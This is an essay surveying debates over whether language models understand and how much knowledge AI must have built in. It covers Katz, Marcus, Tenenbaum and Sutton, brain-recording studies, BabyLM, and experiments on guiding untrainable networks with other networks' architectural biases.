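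In 2015 Katz dismissed machine chess as a hundred-dollar gadget with "a huge lookup table". A lookup table can't explain these proofs, because nobody had written down the answers. His 2019 point about predictable sentences doesn't explain them either. But mathematicians work in symbols and can check every step, and a proof is weak evidence that its author can judge whether a van will fit into a parking space. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes this unevenness as a "jagged frontier", where a model can beat experts at one task and fail at a closely related one.

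Many forecasters still put broad human-level ability decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047. It is therefore respectable to doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon. But these dates don't support Katz's reason for doubt, because someone can expect slow progress without thinking that machines must learn as children do. The panel also answered in April and May, before the December result.

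### Performance and understanding

Katz's defenders can say that none of these scores measures understanding. Researchers were already split on a similar question before today's models existed. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% said yes and 49% said no. Those who say no argue that such a model lacks grounding in experience. For example, it can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt a tickle.

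They have evidence as well as intuition. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of whether a statement fits an argument. Researchers then found that many answers could be guessed from words such as "not". When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues that accuracy alone can't show whether a model understands physics or has seen similar problems before.

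Keller and Eisenmann, by contrast, argue that people who dismiss language models because their training goal is simple misunderstand optimisation. A model trained to predict the next word may develop whatever internal machinery helps it predict, and the studies they review have found parts of models that respond to particular concepts and others that carry out reasoning in several steps. If they are right, Katz's remark that predictive text is "just counting words and numbers" does not apply to the models of 2026, even though they also predict text.

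Katz's defenders can also point out that current models no longer learn from text alone. Many learn from images, and developers train them further by rewarding good solutions to problems, which is a kind of practice. This defence doesn't apply to the Winograd sentences, which text models had already mastered. Developers also added the images and the practice without modelling how babies learn, so if such systems reach human scores on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Katz will have been right that text was not enough but wrong that progress depended on cognitive science.

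Unless some result could count against the defence, it is only a decision about how to use the word "understand". Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* in July 2025, looks for a consistent model of the world. He and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99% of the time, but the map they reconstructed from its answers was incoherent, with invented roads and leaps across Central Park.

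A similar test would work for Katz's box. Researchers could ask a model about objects and containers it had never encountered, in sentences, photographs and videos, and check whether the answers agreed. They could invent a world with different physical laws, so that the model could not rely on anything it had read, and then have a robot do the packing. A machine that passed all these tests would be strong evidence against Katz. Anyone who still denied that it understood would be arguing only about the meaning of "understand". If the machine had learned only from text, passing just the written part would count against the view that understanding needs grounding.

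### What the brain recordings add

In the slides for his 2015 lecture, *Vision and Language*, Katz calls for "flexible, integrated and grounded AI". His group later looked for places in the brain that combine vision and language. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Katz, used recordings from electrodes at 1,090 sites in the brains of seven epilepsy patients, aged 4 to 19, as they watched films.

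The researchers paired film frames with lines of dialogue and fed them into neural networks, some of which handled only images, some only language and some both. They used the numbers inside each network to predict the recorded activity at each site, and tested the predictions on parts of the film they had held back. If a network that combined images and language predicted a site's activity better than any network that handled only one, they counted the site as a candidate for integration. They also compared two image networks with the same design and training pictures, only one of which had also learned from captions.

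An average of about 141 sites, or 13%, passed these tests, which looked either at the moments when words began or at the moments when scenes changed. The combined networks outperformed all the others at both kinds of moment in only 12 sites. Many of the candidate sites lay around the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the side of the brain, where earlier studies had also found integration. The combined networks were worse than the specialised ones at purely visual or linguistic tasks, so their advantage probably didn't come from being better at either.

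The study supports Katz's view that the brain brings sight and language together, but it provides much less evidence about whether a learner needs both. A brain area can combine them in someone who already speaks without having been necessary for learning to speak. Subramaniam and colleagues say that they don't know what these areas do and that better networks might pick out different ones. The sample was also small, with seven young patients.

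The study also doesn't show that a machine would understand more if it worked like the brain. It suggests that a lack of brain-like integration may explain why models that handle both pictures and words have trouble with relations between objects. Testing that would require building a network that integrates sight and language as the brain does, and checking whether it makes fewer of these mistakes.

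## How much must be built in: Katz, Gary Marcus and their opponents

A network that integrated sight and language as the brain does would still need a starting design, and researchers disagree about how much knowledge that design should contain. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that AI needs more innate structure. His case rests on nativism, the view that much of human knowledge, or of the machinery for acquiring it, is innate. Katz shares Marcus's distrust of learning by sheer quantity of data, but he doesn't go as far as nativism in his own remarks.

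### What Katz has said about innateness

In the 2019 interview, Katz told Knight that AI models ought to reflect "what is already known about how humans learn". He never used the word "innate". A nativist could agree with him, and so could someone who thinks babies start with almost nothing, because the two disagree about what is known. The mission statement in MIT CSAIL's profile of his group is equally neutral. It is about modelling how people learn language and how it develops.

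Katz came a little closer in 2015, when he said that our visual system is "tuned to process structures typically found in the world". But that tuning could come from evolution or from a few years of looking at things. In the same lecture he presumed that children learn from examples which verbs behave like "surprise". Some nativists would attribute this knowledge partly to built-in links between meaning and grammar.

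Katz made his most suggestive remark in *A Conversation with Dr. Boris Katz* (2019), a recorded talk to summer students at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), four months after the interview. One student argued that people generalise well because they have seen so much. Katz agreed, but added that a baby does not see a billion images, "and so there is something there" that lets us generalise quickly. He described a four-year-old who gets a toy tractor, sees a real one on a farm months later, and says "tractor", though the real one is huge and a different colour.

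Later in the session he partly withdrew the example, calling it "a bit unfair" because the child had already had four years of experience. He had watched his grandchildren turn a new gadget over, throw it and pick it up again, and thought they might be finding out what stays the same when an object rotates. So the "something" could be innate or a skill that children build up by playing.

Katz also told the students that human vision is "tuned, and some even say biased". He illustrated this with the blurred office video from his 2015 lecture, in which viewers see a phone that is really a shoe and a mouse that is really a stapler. People aren't born expecting to see a computer mouse on a desk, so this bias must come from experience. Katz was impressed by how quickly people drop it when they see the sharp version.

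Katz thought children acquire grammar, vocabulary and object recognition together. He called this "a total miracle" and said "we pretty much have no idea how that works". His suggestions for machines were mostly about design. He noted that the prize-winning vision networks passed information in one direction only, whereas the brain has many connections running back. He also hoped that hybrids of rules and statistics would work better. Calling him a strong nativist is an inference, since no more explicit statement by him on innateness has come to light.

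### What Marcus wants built in

Marcus is much more explicit. In a January 2018 paper on AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, he wrote cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. Researchers who favour a blank slate try to keep the first three as small as possible. Marcus thinks they have kept them too small, and he proposed ten things to build in:

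- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- the distinction between a type, such as dogs, and a token, such as this dog
- a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and individuals that endure over time
- a way to represent what one can do with an object
- spatiotemporal contiguity, roughly the principle that things don't jump from place to place
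- causality
- translational invariance, which means treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears
- a capacity to weigh costs against benefits

An operation over a variable is a rule such as "add -ed to the verb", which works even for a verb the learner has never heard. Children who say "hitted" seem to be using such a rule. When a student asked about overgeneralisation at the July 2019 talk, Katz mentioned "hitted" but drew no conclusion about what children are born with. He said only that machines would first have to learn to generalise at all.

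Much of Marcus's evidence comes from animals and children. Some animals can walk and steer round obstacles within moments of birth, newborn chicks appear to recognise faces, and deaf children may have invented language with no model to copy. He concedes that nobody knows precisely what machinery humans are born with, or how much of it serves only language. The animal examples show that evolution can provide useful knowledge before any learning. This doesn't settle whether engineers must also build knowledge in, because a machine can practise for far longer than an animal.

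AlphaZero seemed to be a counterexample. It mastered chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, which its developers described as learning from a blank slate. Marcus objected that they had built in the rules of each game, a method of searching through possible moves, and a network layout suited to a board, none of which the program learned. He is right, although a search method is very different from a concept like causality.

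In another paper that month, Marcus criticised deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, for needing so much data and for having difficulty telling causes from correlations. In the *New York Times* in September 2025, he again urged developers to build in core concepts such as time, space and causality as a remedy.

### A machine that starts like a baby

Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, also wants machines to start with some knowledge, and has tried to write that knowledge as working programs. According to MIT Technology Review's *Boosting AI’s IQ* (2018), the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke convinced him that the brain is set up to develop certain concepts. Jean Piaget had believed that children are around eight months old when they begin to understand that hidden objects still exist. Spelke found some form of this understanding at two to three months, which leaves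 some time for learning it, but much less.

One of Tenenbaum's programs predicts whether a tower of ten blocks will fall. It takes in the blocks' positions and runs simulations with built-in physics, and its predictions correlated strongly with people's. Another, from 2015, took a single unfamiliar letter, inferred the strokes that had probably produced it, and drew new versions that most judges could not tell from people's drawings. This is close to the feat Katz admired in the child with the tractor. The program could do this because its designers had filmed 20 people writing and built in what they learned about strokes, but neither program could do the other's task.

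The larger aim, in Tenenbaum's words, is a machine that "starts like a baby and learns like a child". In 2018 he thought this would almost certainly take more than ten years and might not happen in our lifetimes. *What children can teach us about building better AI*, published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in November 2025, reports a first step. In a US military research agency's competition to build machines with an infant's common sense, an MIT system succeeded on 98% of tasks based on infant development. Tenenbaum said there was still a long way to go.

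Katz, Marcus and Tenenbaum all think that AI should learn from the study of people, and that current systems need far too many examples. They differ over what a child starts with. Marcus lists concepts and general machinery for handling symbols. Tenenbaum wants working models of physics and of other people's goals, and checks them against how babies behave. Katz talks mainly about what reaches the child's senses, and leaves the starting point open. His group's captioned-video parser began with rules and vision models supplied by people, but nobody offered these as an account of what babies know.

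One finding supports Katz's emphasis on experience. Dick Held and Pawan Sinha tested people born blind after doctors restored their sight. At first the patients struggled to identify by sight a shape they had just felt, but they improved within days. The link between touch and sight seems to need experience, though so little that a nativist could say the brain was already prepared. Held and Sinha's work came up in MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, a panel that included Tenenbaum and Spelke.

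### Sutton's bitter lesson

On 13 March 2019, the day Katz's interview appeared, the computer scientist Rich Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson", the best-known argument against building in knowledge. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. His essay looks back over 70 years of AI and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build in what they know about the subject, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a general method such as search or learning overtakes their systems because it can use more computing power.

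Sutton advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or multiple agents, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down. He said they should build in only methods that can discover those contents. This advice is almost the reverse of Marcus's list. Katz's START fits Sutton's account rather well, since its rules worked immediately but its knowledge grew only as fast as people could add to it.

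In July 2019, a student put a version of the argument to Katz, pointing out that bigger vision networks do better. Katz admitted that he had expected the steady gains on ImageNet to disappear on ObjectNet, his group's harder test, and was encouraged that they had not. He still insisted that machines needed new ideas as well as more examples. Later systems have closed most of the gap with general methods, so the evidence so far favors Sutton's view on object recognition.

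Marcus replies that many celebrated successes are hybrids. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. Marcus pointed out that a hand-written algorithm had worked out which faces to turn, and that the network had learned only how to move the fingers. The example shows that builders still find hand-written parts useful. Sutton could answer that he was describing which methods work best over decades, and that a cube-solving routine is the kind of component learning may replace.

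Tenenbaum makes a different objection, that "many if not most" innovations in AI came from people interested in human intelligence. Sutton's own field borrowed from psychologists who studied how animals learn. But its researchers borrowed a way of learning, which Sutton's essay allows, and left out what the animals know.

In a September 2025 interview, Sutton said that language models learn by imitating people but should learn from their own experience. Marcus welcomed this as a change of mind. Sutton's view is closer to Katz's than to Marcus's, since a machine that learns by acting in the world need not start with any concepts.

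### Grammar without grammar rules

Nativists have made some of their boldest claims about language. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that children have mechanisms specifically for learning it, and the MIT panel asked whether more general mechanisms might be enough. Language models are relevant to this question because their designers don't program in what a noun is or the rule that verbs agree with subjects.

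In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested whether networks trained only to predict words could make a verb agree with a distant subject. The tests included grammatical nonsense, like Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that the networks couldn't rely on meaning or familiar word pairs. The networks did better than chance in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, so they had evidently learned something about sentence structure from examples.

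The usual reply is that language models receive far more data than children do. Laura Schulz, an MIT psychologist, compared the data behind GPT-4 with what a child receives and said the difference was "like the population of Tokyo versus this room". The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, therefore limits entrants to 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by the age of 13, or to 10 million in a smaller division. One of its tests presents pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability.

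In the first round, the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Entrants who tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard mostly gained little. The 2024 round gives Katz's view little support, because no entry in the division for models that learned from pictures as well as words beat the organisers' baselines. That result may reflect the methods people tried more than the value of pictures. For 2025 the organisers allowed at most ten passes through the text, after earlier entries had gone over it many more times.

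If a model learns grammar from text, then the text contains enough information for some learner without built-in grammar rules. This rules out the strongest nativist claim, that no such learner could exist. It doesn't show how children learn grammar, because two learners can make the same judgements in different ways, and one that needs a thousandth of the data may well start with more built in. BabyLM reduces the difference in the amount of data, but other differences remain. For example, its texts are already divided into words, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

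The head start also need not be grammatical. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that what evolution gives an infant "really has very little to do with language" and comes from much more general problems of reasoning and learning. If so, nativists could be right that babies are born with a head start but wrong that it includes grammar.

Language models aren't blank slates either. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on English text from the BabyLM dataset and on altered versions that no human community would speak. Some versions shuffled the words, and one put a verb's ending several words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily. Nobody had given them a rule against the altered versions, so the difference came from the network's design and the way it learns.

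### Borrowing a bias from an untrained network

Katz has co-written two papers about preferences of this kind in a network's architecture, the way its parts connect. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a picture, so it processes neighbouring points together and responds to an edge in much the same way wherever the edge is. A fully connected network links every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and has no such preference. When researchers train one on photographs, it tends to memorise them and then fails on new ones.

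Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, asked whether a network could acquire another's preferences without copying its architecture. In their method, called guidance, a "target" network and a "guide" receive the same batch of inputs, usually 256. At each layer, the researchers measure how alike the target's responses are for every pair of inputs, and do the same for the guide. A score called centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two patterns and equals 1 when they match. The target then learns by reducing

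task error + Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the paired layers. The guide never changes. A trained guide can pass on knowledge as well as preferences, but one with random settings knows nothing about the task, so any help must come from its architecture.

| Target network and task | Alone | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected, naming objects | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
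| Wide fully connected, naming objects | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Deep convolutional, naming objects | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| Recurrent, copying a sequence | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
| Recurrent, predicting text (lower is better) | 69.2 | 40.0 | 59.6 |

The object scores count an answer as correct if any of the model's five guesses is right. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, guided the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. The text scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts the next word.

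The most surprising result is in the first row. The untrained guide scored 0.24% on its own, no better than guessing, yet it raised the target from under 2% to 13%. An untrained guide did not help the deep convolutional network, probably because guide and target already had nearly the same architecture. To test whether targets pick up something specific from their guides, Subramaniam and colleagues gave two fully connected networks different guides. The networks' mistakes came to differ in much the same way as the guides' mistakes.

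The deep fully connected network still avoided memorising when the guide was removed after only 150 training steps. Its trouble may therefore lie in its initial weights. MIT EECS's *Guided learning lets “untrainable” neural networks realize their potential* describes a later experiment in which a few steps of practice with a guide on random noise were enough to keep such a network stable. The standard alternative, in which a student network copies a teacher's final outputs, failed completely when the teacher was untrained.

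The researchers acknowledge that a network is still useless if it names only 13% of objects correctly in five guesses. They did not tune the systems for the best scores or train them until they stopped improving. The method also needs a guide whose architecture already suits the task, so someone must find that architecture first.

*Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, a follow-up by Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, appeared in December 2025 and is named after the ship whose planks were all replaced. The researchers replaced a guide network's layers one at a time. After each replacement they trained all the new layers together to match the guide's responses, and then they trained the finished network on the task. Starting from a trained convolutional network that scored 69.7% with one guess, they produced a fully connected network that scored 62.1%. With an untrained guide, the fully connected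 network scored 60.9%. The same design scored only 40.0% when they trained it directly with a matching amount of computation.

They also turned GPT-2, the model Katz discussed with Knight, into a recurrent network. The recurrent network's perplexity was 50.6, or 58.3 with an untrained guide, compared with 119.4 when trained directly and 37.5 for GPT-2. The converted networks usually performed worse than their guides, and the gradual process takes more computation than fitting all the layers at once. One image network did not improve with an untrained guide under one of the two similarity measures.

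### Inductive biases and innate concepts

These experiments give Marcus less support than they might seem to, because showing that a good inductive bias helps doesn't settle whether designers should build in objects or causes. Every learner needs some inductive bias to generalise. Sutton accepts this too, and he notes in his essay that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances.

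An innate concept has content, so a baby born with the concept of an object would expect a ball behind a screen to still be there before being taught anything about balls. An untrained convolutional network has no such expectations, and its architecture only makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Marcus's list includes both innate concepts and architectural biases of this kind. Convolutional networks already approximate one item, translational invariance, but causality and enduring individuals have no counterpart in a network with random weights. The papers Katz co-wrote are about architectural biases, the weaker kind of innate structure, and neither is about children.

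In the follow-up, the fully connected networks ended up with no convolutions but kept most of the benefit. Subramaniam and colleagues therefore describe architectural preferences as "scaffolds" for training that a finished network can do without. Marcus could hardly say the same about the concept of an object, since people use it all their lives.
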